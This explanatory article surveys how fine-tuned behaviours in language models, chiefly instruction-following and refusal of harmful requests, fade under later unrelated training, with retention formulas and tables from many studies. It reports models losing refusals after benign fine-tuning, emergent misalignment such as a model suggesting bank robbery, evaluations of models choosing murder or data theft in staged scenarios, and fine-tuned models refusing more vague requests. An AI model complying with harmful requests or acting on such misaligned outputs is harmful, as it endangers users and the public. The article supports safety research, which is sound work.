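# How fine-tuned behaviours in language models fade under later, unrelated training

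## What does it mean for a fine-tuned behaviour to decay, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text corpus, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but makes an awkward assistant. For example, it may answer a question and then follow it with more questions. Some developers then add midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on selected or synthetic documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a reward signal reinforces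 the better ones. Post-training is largely responsible for the model following instructions, refusing harmful requests and holding to particular values.

All these stages change the same network, mostly by adjusting the same numbers, its weights. Later training on something else can therefore weaken a behaviour that fine-tuning established, and this weakening is called decay.

Developers have several reasons to keep training a model that already behaves as they want. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, describe post-training pipelines with many steps, often using data on the scale of early pretraining. A model that learns to refuse in an early step then goes through all the later ones. Other companies may then adapt the finished model. In 2023, Meta's guide to its Llama 2 models suggested fine-tuning them for custom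 products, and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, imagine a customer who turns an aligned model into a tutor for high-school students and trusts its original safeguards to carry over. Adapting another developer's chat model is common enough that Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, ran all their experiments on instruction-tuned models, further trained on legal and medical data.

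### Three checkpoints

An experiment on decay needs three versions of a model: the base model, the model after the original fine-tuning that teaches the behaviour, and the model after any later training. Researchers run the same test on each. The base model's score shows how much of the behaviour was there before fine-tuning, and the rise from that score to the second shows how much fine-tuning added. Researchers need both scores to work out how much of that gain remains after the later training.

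Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, built this design from scratch with small models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one of their four pipelines, the model learns from general web text, then from FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, and finally from chemistry text. The chemistry stage isn't meant to teach anything about instructions, so a worse result on FLAN at the end is decay. Two of the other pipelines put music-related text in the middle, so what fades is knowledge of a subject rather than a behaviour in the ordinary sense, though it also came from fine-tuning.

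The "base" score is the model's score before it acquired the behaviour under study, however much other training it had already had. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) work with Qwen3-32B, which was already a chat model when other researchers gave it a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence, meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. The base score in this case is the chat model's score before it acquired that outlook.

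Decay here means the loss of behaviour learned in post-training, whereas much of the literature on forgetting studies other losses. Harmon and colleagues, for example, compare what a model knows before and after post-training, so their results concern pretrained knowledge, and post-training is the suspected cause of the loss. Thede and colleagues cover both kinds of loss, since they distinguish what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions. This distinction matters because a knowledge test alone can miss other changes. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a hard knowledge test, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4% and its verbosity score by 4.3%.

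### Catastrophic forgetting

The observation that new training can wipe out old learning goes back to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1+1 and 9+1. Once it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on the sums that involve adding two. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round, the network answered none of them correctly. Researchers have called this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting ever since.

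French explains the forgetting by how the weights change. The network learns the first sums by finding a combination of weights that gets them right. Ordinary training on the next sums then moves the weights to a combination that gets those right, without accounting for errors on the first sums. Sometimes a very small change in the weights is enough to ruin performance on the first sums.

How far this applies to language models has to be tested. A network trained on only seventeen sums is very different from one trained on much of the web, and French reports later work in which prior training on random samples from a well-structured domain made the catastrophic effect disappear. Harmon and colleagues likewise found mostly low to moderate losses in the post-training pipelines that developers use. These findings concern knowledge, though, and don't show how well a behaviour such as refusing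 persists.

### Unrelated data, contradicting data and emergent misalignment

The new sums in the 1989 experiment were unrelated to the old ones in the sense that matters for decay, because they neither demonstrated the earlier answers nor contradicted them. For example, 2+3=5 is consistent with 1+3=4 but doesn't demonstrate it. McCloskey and Cohen also ran a version closer to a classic memory experiment, in which people learn to pair a nonsense syllable with one adjective and must then pair the same syllable with another, so the new lesson does contradict the old one. People forgot the first pairing gradually, but the network again forgot it catastrophically.

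For a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, contradicting data would pair harmful requests with compliant answers, while unrelated data would be chemistry text or maths problems. If refusals disappear after training on the contradicting data, the model has learned what the data taught, and the result is little evidence of how well the refusals would have survived other training. De la Fuente and Conmy use the term "wash-out" for erosion under unrelated training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "benign tampering" for a similar situation, in which further fine-tuning is not adversarial but may accidentally degrade the effects of post-training. Erosion does not always occur, and the models in that study generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training.

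The two kinds of data are harder to separate than they seem. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited models so that they stopped refusing, then trained them on data in which about 0.1% of the examples opposed the edit, for instance by showing refusals. The paper's reason for including these examples was that training perfectly orthogonal to a behaviour would put no pressure on it. That is true if "orthogonal" describes the effect on the weights, but not necessarily if it only means that the data is about another subject, as the addition sums showed. In a set of 10,000 examples, 0.1% is ten refusals, so if the model starts refusing again, it is difficult to tell whether those ten or the other 9,990 caused it.

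It is also unclear whether general instruction datasets count as unrelated training. Alpaca, a popular one, contains no harmful requests, but nearly every example shows an assistant doing what it is told. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on such data might weaken safety either because the model forgets its safety training or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The data are unrelated to refusing under the first explanation, but slightly contradict it under the second.

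Emergent misalignment often comes up in the same discussions but is a different phenomenon. A developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and the model begins to misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to a user who wanted quick money. The user had asked for nothing harmful, so the response did not result from a weakened refusal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the effect as related to the loss of refusals but distinct from it.

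Wang and colleagues provide good evidence for treating them as separate. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never had safety training to make it refuse. It also became broadly misaligned, even though it had no habit of refusing to lose. Models trained on correct advice in the same domains did not become misaligned. Domingues and colleagues included the same check in their benchmark. For twelve of their thirteen bad datasets, they trained a control on identical prompts with well-behaved answers, and the controls showed almost none of the effect.

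One experiment can still fall into more than one category. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning lowered one model's score on a set of general alignment questions by 0.46, so the contradicting data affected behaviour well beyond its own subject. Emergent misalignment is itself a fine-tuned behaviour and can also decay. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code.

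### What researchers measure

The most direct measure is loss on held-out data from the original fine-tuning, meaning examples of the same kind that the model never trained on. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30, so lower loss is better. Feng and colleagues measure this loss right after post-training and again after later training, alongside the losses on the new task and on pretraining text. They prefer it to accuracy because models as small as theirs score near chance on many tasks, where accuracy is mostly noise, while loss changes smoothly. However, loss can miss changes in behaviour. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its response, and a change in those words may hardly affect an average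 over thousands of tokens.

Instruction-following tests measure behaviour directly. The usual one is IFEval, whose prompts include requirements a program can check, such as writing entirely in lowercase. Its strict prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model meets every requirement. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models fine-tuned for mathematics with the models they came from. The fine-tuned models averaged 52.7% and their parents 71.3%. For eight coding models, the averages were 45.1% and 75.0%. At least part of this loss is decay of a fine-tuned behaviour, because the parents include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions in post-training. The paper itself describes instruction-following as a general capability of the parent models.

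The standard measure for refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but papers define it differently. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate counts only responses graded 5. Domingues and colleagues grade coherence separately, because a model that has started to produce nonsense is neither refusing nor helping. They also use two judge models and vary the cut-off scores to see how much the results depend on each. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, but results from the same test on the same model can be compared at different points in its training. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), for example, the rate for a model trained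 to remove harmful abilities rose to about 40% after further training on 400 Alpaca examples.

KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions have changed, without testing any particular behaviour. At each position in a text, it is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over every possible next token, where *p* is the probability the earlier model gives that token and *q* is the probability the later model gives it. The total is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as their predictions become more different. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has only two possible responses to a request, and its chance of refusing falls from 98% to 54%. The divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.54) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.46), or about 0.52 with natural logarithms. A model that still refused every time but in entirely new words could have a larger divergence, so the measure does not show which behaviours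 a model has lost. The meaning of a figure also depends on which distributions it compares. Tang and colleagues, for example, use KL divergence for the distance between a model and an ideal answerer, not between earlier and later versions of a model.

### Retention

Scores in points do not show how much of the original fine-tuning is left. Retention does:

retention = (score after later training − base score) / (score after original fine-tuning − base score)

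Suppose a base model refuses 10% of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model 98%, and the model after later training 54%. The original fine-tuning added 88 points, of which 44 remain, so retention is 44/88, or 0.5. A value of 1 means that the behaviour is intact and 0 that the model is back where it began. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible too, if later training pushes the model past its starting point or strengthens the behaviour. The starting levels make a great difference, as three invented cases with the same fall of 44 points show:

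| Base model | After original fine-tuning | After later training | Fall in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 54% | 44 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 98% | 54% | 44 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 60% | 16% | 44 | 0.12 |

The final score in the middle row is the same as in the row above, but here the base model already refused half of the requests, so later training has undone nearly everything that fine-tuning added. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) makes a similar point about unlearning, which aims to lower a score. A final score of 0.2 is excellent for a model that started at 0.9 but mediocre for one that started at 0.4.

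The formula also works for measures on which lower is better. If the attack success rate is 90% for the base model, 2% after fine-tuning and 46% after later training, retention is (46 − 90)/(2 − 90), again 0.5. De la Fuente and Conmy report their results in nearly this form. They score a model by how often it chooses murder or data theft in staged scenarios. At its worst point during later training, one version had lost 88% of the gap between its fine-tuned score and the base score, a retention of 0.12. Another version, which had gone through midtraining before fine-tuning, lost 39%, a retention of 0.61. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact values.

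Retention cannot be computed without a base score. The mathematics models of Tang and colleagues scored 18.6 points lower than their parent models on IFEval. Retention is 0.60 if the parents would have scored 25% before they learned to follow instructions, but 0.29 if they would have scored 45%. Many papers report only scores from before and after the later training, and they summarise the difference in different ways. Thede and colleagues give the percentage change from the model they started with, and call a fall of more than 20% catastrophic. *InstructReplay* (2026) averages the points lost across five tests, counting any gain as zero. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) uses "retention" to mean the average score on tasks that the latest training did not target.

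An average can also hide changes in both directions. Harmon and colleagues therefore follow individual questions and count those that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also correct for chance, because when two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the second will appear to have "forgotten" a quarter of them. Retention measures only outputs, so a value of 0 does not show that the network has lost whatever produced the behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) emphasises this distinction.

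Retention is an unreliable measure when fine-tuning had only a small effect. If fine-tuning raised a score by four points, an error of two points in the final test shifts retention by 0.5. Retention can also mislead when the later training would change the base model's behaviour too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) encountered this problem in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They had used four methods to train Google's small Gemma-2-2B-it model to ignore unsupported hints such as "I believe the answer is B". After 125 further steps on harmless instruction data, the four versions had lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement, a retention of 0.81 to 0.55. But the original Gemma, which had never learned to ignore hints, also followed them more after the same 125 steps. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the loss for every method was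 within the variation between training runs.

The remedy is to give the base model the same later training and compare the fine-tuned model with the result. If this training lowered the base model's refusal rate in the first example from 10% to 4%, the surviving effect would be 54 − 4 = 50 points out of 88, and retention would be 0.57 instead of 0.5.

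## What happens to instruction-following when a chat model is trained further?

A simple way to update a chat model is continued pretraining, which trains it on more raw text, such as recent news or documents in another language, with no instructions or replies. This text is unrelated to behaving as an assistant, so a loss of that behaviour is mostly decay.

In an early study, *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and compared the result with the original chat model and the base model. The table gives three of their measures, along with retention calculated from their scores. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that are duplicates, toxicity is the percentage of outputs that a classifier flags, and truthfulness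 is a score on questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Measure | Prompts | Base model | Chat model | After Chinese text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | English | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Repetition | Chinese | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Toxicity | English | 20.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | Chinese | 24.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 0.78 |
| Truthfulness | English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 0.21 |
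| Truthfulness | Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 0.68 |

Repetition and toxicity got much worse with Chinese prompts and hardly changed with English ones. Truthfulness showed the opposite pattern, but chat training had raised it by only four to six points, so its retention figures are less reliable. Pretrained knowledge was largely unaffected. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 46.6% to 49.1%, and three other tests moved by less than two points.

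The retention of 0.35 for repetition may overstate the decay. Given a Chinese prompt, the original chat model replied in Chinese only 1% of the time and otherwise nearly always in English. After the new training, it replied in Chinese 84% of the time. The original model's low repetition score on Chinese prompts therefore mostly measured repetition in English replies, and chat training may never have fixed repetition in Chinese.

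Li and Lee also tried to protect the chat behaviour by limiting which weights they trained, but none of the variants both switched reliably to Chinese and stayed fluent. Freezing the first or last ten layers, or one type of component throughout, still produced repetitive Chinese. They also tried LoRA, which freezes all the original weights and trains small added matrices. At a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), LoRA kept repetition down to 0.24, but the model replied in Chinese only 29% of the time. At ten times that rate, it replied in Chinese 91% of the time, but repetition reached 0.62.

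### How far instruction-following scores fall

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured how well Llama 3 8B Instruct followed instructions after further training on up to 1 billion tokens of news. The training data came from about 2 million articles, mostly from 2024. The model's strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell from 35.3% to 29.2% after 100 million tokens, 26.8% after 500 million and 22.6% after 1 billion.

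They also gave the base model the same training, as a control. It scored 9.1% before the news and 9.8% after all of it. The surviving effect of chat training is therefore 22.6 − 9.8 = 12.8 points out of an original 26.2, a retention of 0.49.

Training on much less text can do similar damage. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models for one pass over 5,000 synthetic news passages that reported changes to known facts. In a separate run, they used 3,226 biomedical documents. The table shows IFEval scores and, again, the retention calculated from them.

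| Model | Base | Chat | After news | Retention | After biomedical text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 0.37 | 75.2 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 0.70 | 70.9 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 0.75 | 85.3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 0.58 | 87.9 | 1.10 |

Llama lost more points than any other model after further training on news, but it kept the largest share of its gain from post-training. That gain was large because its base model could hardly follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly fewer points, but they made up nearly two-thirds of its gain.

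The biomedical text did less harm than the invented news in every case. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to the biomedical text being closer to what the models already knew. Before training, the models answered 68% to 79% of the biomedical questions correctly but only 15% to 26% of the news questions. The size of the fall also depends on the learning rate. These results come from the rate at which each model learned the most. At a lower rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points on IFEval instead of 15 and still answered 36% of the news questions correctly, compared with 41% at the higher rate.

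Drops in instruction-following scores are hard to compare across papers, even when the papers use the same test, IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 35.5% in the tables of Jindal and colleagues and 85.3% in those of Padmanabhan and colleagues. IFEval has several scoring rules, but even the most lenient one raises the lower figure only to 54.8%, so the rest of the gap probably comes from how each team formatted the prompts.

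Training a chat model on tasks rather than raw text can weaken its instruction-following a great deal, as in Tang and colleagues' maths and coding models, or hardly at all. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an IFEval score of 82.5% before training and between 80.5% and 83.8% after training on each of three tasks. The model in that paper learned from its own outputs. Teaching a chat model to handle images can also weaken its instruction-following. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a marked decline in Llama 2-Chat 7B after training on a widely used set of instructions about images.

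### Which behaviours change most

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran seven tests on each model and found that scores fell most in instruction-following, maths and coding, the skills that post-training had improved most. The correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that further training moves a model back towards its pretrained state.

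The pattern is suggestive, but each correlation rests on only seven tests. Llama's result depends largely on one of them, IFEval, which had a post-training gain of 70 points. Qwen3-8B gives evidence both for and against a return to the base model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, the base model scored 56.5% and the chat model 47.4%, and the news training raised the chat model's score to 53.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model also scored higher than the chat model, by 47.4% to 34.7%, but the same training lowered the chat model's score further, to 26.9%.

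At Jindal and colleagues' earliest checkpoint, after 100 million tokens, Llama 3 had already lost 6 points on IFEval, while its MMLU score had risen by 2. They also scored the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, first counting correct answers anywhere in the response and then counting only those in the required format. Both scores started at 75%. They fell to 69% and 65% after 100 million tokens, and to 68% and 55% after 1 billion, so the model increasingly solved problems without presenting the answer as required. Not all of this is decay of chat training, because a gap also opened in the base model, where both scores started at about 49% and ended at 47% and 39%.

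CapTrack, an evaluation by Thede and colleagues, covers many more behaviours, in three groups. "CAN" covers abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and handling other languages. "WILL" covers defaults, such as whether the model answers a vague request, how much it includes and how long its answers are. "HOW" covers how reliably the model follows instructions, keeps to an output format, uses tools, cites sources and keeps track of earlier requests in the conversation. The suite uses 28 existing benchmarks and 52 measures. A language model acts as judge for 14 of those measures, and the reported changes varied little across the ten judges that Thede and colleagues compared.

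One study tested seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, after training them further for legal or medical work. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. DPO makes the model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The third method was supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

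Some of the largest changes were in default style. The table shows the percentage change from the starting model after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, averaged within each family.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bullets, tables and similar formatting | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
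| Instruction-following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

Gemma became 54.9% less likely to attempt underspecified requests and Llama 17.5% less likely, as both refused more often. Llama became 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns, and Gemma 10.2% worse. Performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4%, with the largest drop in Llama. Reading comprehension and faithfulness to sources changed little in any family, and the handling of long documents was mostly stable. Knowledge scores fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mainly because of maths and coding questions. Model size made no consistent difference.

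An instruction-following score can fail to reflect most of the changes in a model's behaviour after further training. Gemma's score fell by only 2.9%, but its answers became 39% shorter and it refused far more of the vague requests.

These results differ in kind from those for raw text, however, because every example in supervised fine-tuning contains an answer of a certain length and layout, and the model may have adopted that style. Thede and colleagues also found that answer lengths became more uniform, which fits this explanation. If so, the new training replaced the old style, and the change is not decay under unrelated training. The change is not necessarily harmful either, as some users may prefer shorter answers. CapTrack also lacks the base-model scores needed to calculate retention.

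DPO caused a much smaller average loss than supervised fine-tuning, 2.7% against 12.7%, with the same amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning also reduced Llama's loss in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Llama may have learned the behaviour anew rather than recovered it, since the preferred responses are examples of good answers. Legal content does not seem to be the main cause of the losses. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data, some behaviours declined less and others more.

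### Adding the chat training back

Developers can avoid training the chat model on raw text at all. They train the base model on the new text instead, then add the saved difference between the old chat model and the old base model:

new chat model = updated base model + (old chat model − old base model)

The calculation applies to each weight separately. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the old base model and 0.53 in the old chat model, so chat training added 0.03. If training on the new text moves the base model's weight to 0.48, adding 0.03 gives 0.51 for the new chat model. The procedure needs no instruction data and no further training. Huang, Li and colleagues (*Chat Vector*, 2023) call the difference between the old models' weights a chat vector, and Jindal and colleagues call it an instruction residual.

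In Jindal and colleagues' experiment, the method more than made up for the loss on IFEval. After they trained the base model on 1 billion tokens of news and added the residual, it scored 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the original chat model and 22.6% for the chat model trained directly on the news. But the method did not restore the required format on GSM8K. The combined model scored 49.5% by that count, lower than the 55.4% from training the chat model directly. They did not test knowledge of the news, so it is unclear whether the combined model had learned it.

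Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, checked for new knowledge on a very small scale. They trained Llama 3.1 base models on a document about an invented neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, and then added the chat difference. The combined models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him correctly, while the ordinary chat models answered none. IFEval scores rose slightly, from 71.5% to 73.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 87.7% to 90.8% for the 70-billion one. However, the smaller model's tool-use score fell from 67.9% to 56.5% and its coding score from 69.5% to 60.4%. This was a mild test, since the smaller model had only 125 short steps of training on the document.

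Huang and colleagues used far more text, training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then fine-tuned it on about 80,000 Chinese instructions and added the chat vector. They also put Llama 2's chat model through the same two stages of training. GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 questions, giving the model with the vector an average of 7.37 out of 10 and the directly trained chat model 6.46. The model with the vector also retained more of the safety training, with 2.5% of its responses to prompts about crime and illegal activity being unsafe, compared with 14.5% for the directly trained model.

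Adding the vector can also bring back habits the developer may not want. Li and Lee found that Llama 2's chat model tends to answer Chinese prompts in English, and adding its vector can restore that tendency. When Huang and colleagues added it to another Chinese version of Llama, only 21% of the model's answers to a set of safety prompts were in Chinese. Adding the vector at half strength raised this to nearly 100%, but the average rating of the answers fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and the share of unsafe responses to prompts involving insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half strength worked well only when the model had already been fine-tuned on Chinese instructions.

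*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) found a milder trade-off in ordinary chat models. Reducing the weight difference made them better at learning from examples in a prompt but somewhat worse at following open-ended instructions.

The method also depends on how much the base model has changed. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this with five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published versions from different points in its training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on maths instructions, saved the weight difference and added it to the others, so the results concern a maths skill rather than instruction-following in general. The final checkpoint, from the end of midtraining, scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. Adding the difference from a checkpoint halfway through midtraining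 instead raised the score from 65.5% to 77.1%, while adding the difference from an early pretraining checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the two models' weights are close together. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and the benefit sometimes went only one way. The difference from the end of the main pretraining stage raised the mid-midtraining checkpoint's score from 64.5% to 68.6%, but the reverse transfer lowered the other checkpoint's score from 24.4% to 22.6%. Lin and colleagues also suggest that stronger base models make better use of a transferred difference, which would explain the one-way benefit.

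Transfers between successive releases of a model can work well. Lin and colleagues added the difference between Llama 3's chat and base weights to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The result scored 83.3% on IFEval, compared with 80.5% for Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. But the old difference doesn't include skills that were added only in the newer post-training. In Cao and colleagues' version of the same transfer, the combined 8B model scored 51.9% on API-Bank, a test of tool use, compared with 82.1% for Meta's newer chat model.

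The addition itself takes almost no computation. Jindal and colleagues estimate that repeating Llama 3's instruction fine-tuning would take about 2,000 times as much computation as training on 100 million tokens of news, though this is probably too high because it assumes that every instruction example is 8,192 tokens long. The main limitation is that the developer needs the weights of both the old base model and the old chat model, which rules out any model released only as a chat version. Both must also have the same architecture as the updated model. If the new training extended the vocabulary, as with one Chinese model that Huang and colleagues used, the developer has to leave the vocabulary-dependent layers out of the addition.

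Small models seem to benefit less. When Jindal and colleagues added the residual from Qwen 2.5 to the Qwen 2 base model, both with 1.5 billion parameters, the IFEval score rose only from 14.1% to 14.2%. But Qwen 2's own chat model scored just 15.7%, so there was little instruction-following to restore. For developers without a suitable pair of models, *IKnow* (2025) proposes changing the data instead, by presenting the raw text as instructions and responses. This improved question answering in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

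A poor transfer can still be useful to a developer who has instruction data. After further fine-tuning on the maths instructions, the OLMo checkpoint that had dropped to 19.6% reached 78.6%, three points more than the same fine-tuning achieved without the transfer.

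## How much do refusals weaken after training on harmless data?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that further training can weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In later studies, the loss of refusals has ranged from none to near-total.

### The first experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on datasets meant to make models more useful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers. LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images, so the researchers used it only for Llama, which they connected to an image encoder. They trained each model for one pass through the data. They trained all of Llama's weights with the officially recommended settings, but OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes.

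They then tested the models on their 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 gave the worst grade, 5 out of 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

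The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, a standing instruction before the user's request. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same in training and in both tests, so a change of prompt does not explain the rises.

Without base-model scores, these results give only an upper limit on retention. If the base models had answered every harmful request, retention after Alpaca would be 0.84 for Llama and 0.72 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The true figures are probably lower, because base models do not answer every such request. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), the base version of the open model OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to 39% of requests on a different test. If the base models for Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same rate, retention would be 0.59 for Llama and 0.21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

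The training settings also affected how much refusals weakened. Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment on Llama with a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update of the weights). Both changes generally led to more harmful answers, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. More passes through the data did not consistently increase harmful answers. The researchers suspect that overfitting also made the models worse at answering harmful requests.

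Refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other seven categories of harm, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these four categories less well, or that the difference comes from the pretraining data. Each category has only 30 test instructions, but the pattern recurred in all five experiments, so it is unlikely to be noise.

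### Newer chat models

Some newer models have lost far more of their refusals after far less training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of two chat models on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. On the test set from Qi and colleagues, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on 100 Dolly examples had similar effects. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to a broken link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

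This training also did a lot of other damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely better than guessing, so few developers would have released the model. The results with LoRA are closer to what a careful developer might see. After 100 examples, Llama's attack success rate was only 2.4%, lower than before training. After 5,000 it reached 44.8%, while MMLU fell by just three points. Qwen's rate with LoRA was only 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

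Training on a specific task often changes refusals much less. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026) used LoRA to train four chat models on school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. For each combination of model and task, they chose the version that did best on the task, as a developer would. They then gave each chosen version 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses it labelled harmful.

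| Model | Before | Maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Training on maths and science changed the rates of three models by less than two points and made Qwen3 4B much safer. The two large rises after multiple-choice training are misleading, as explained below.

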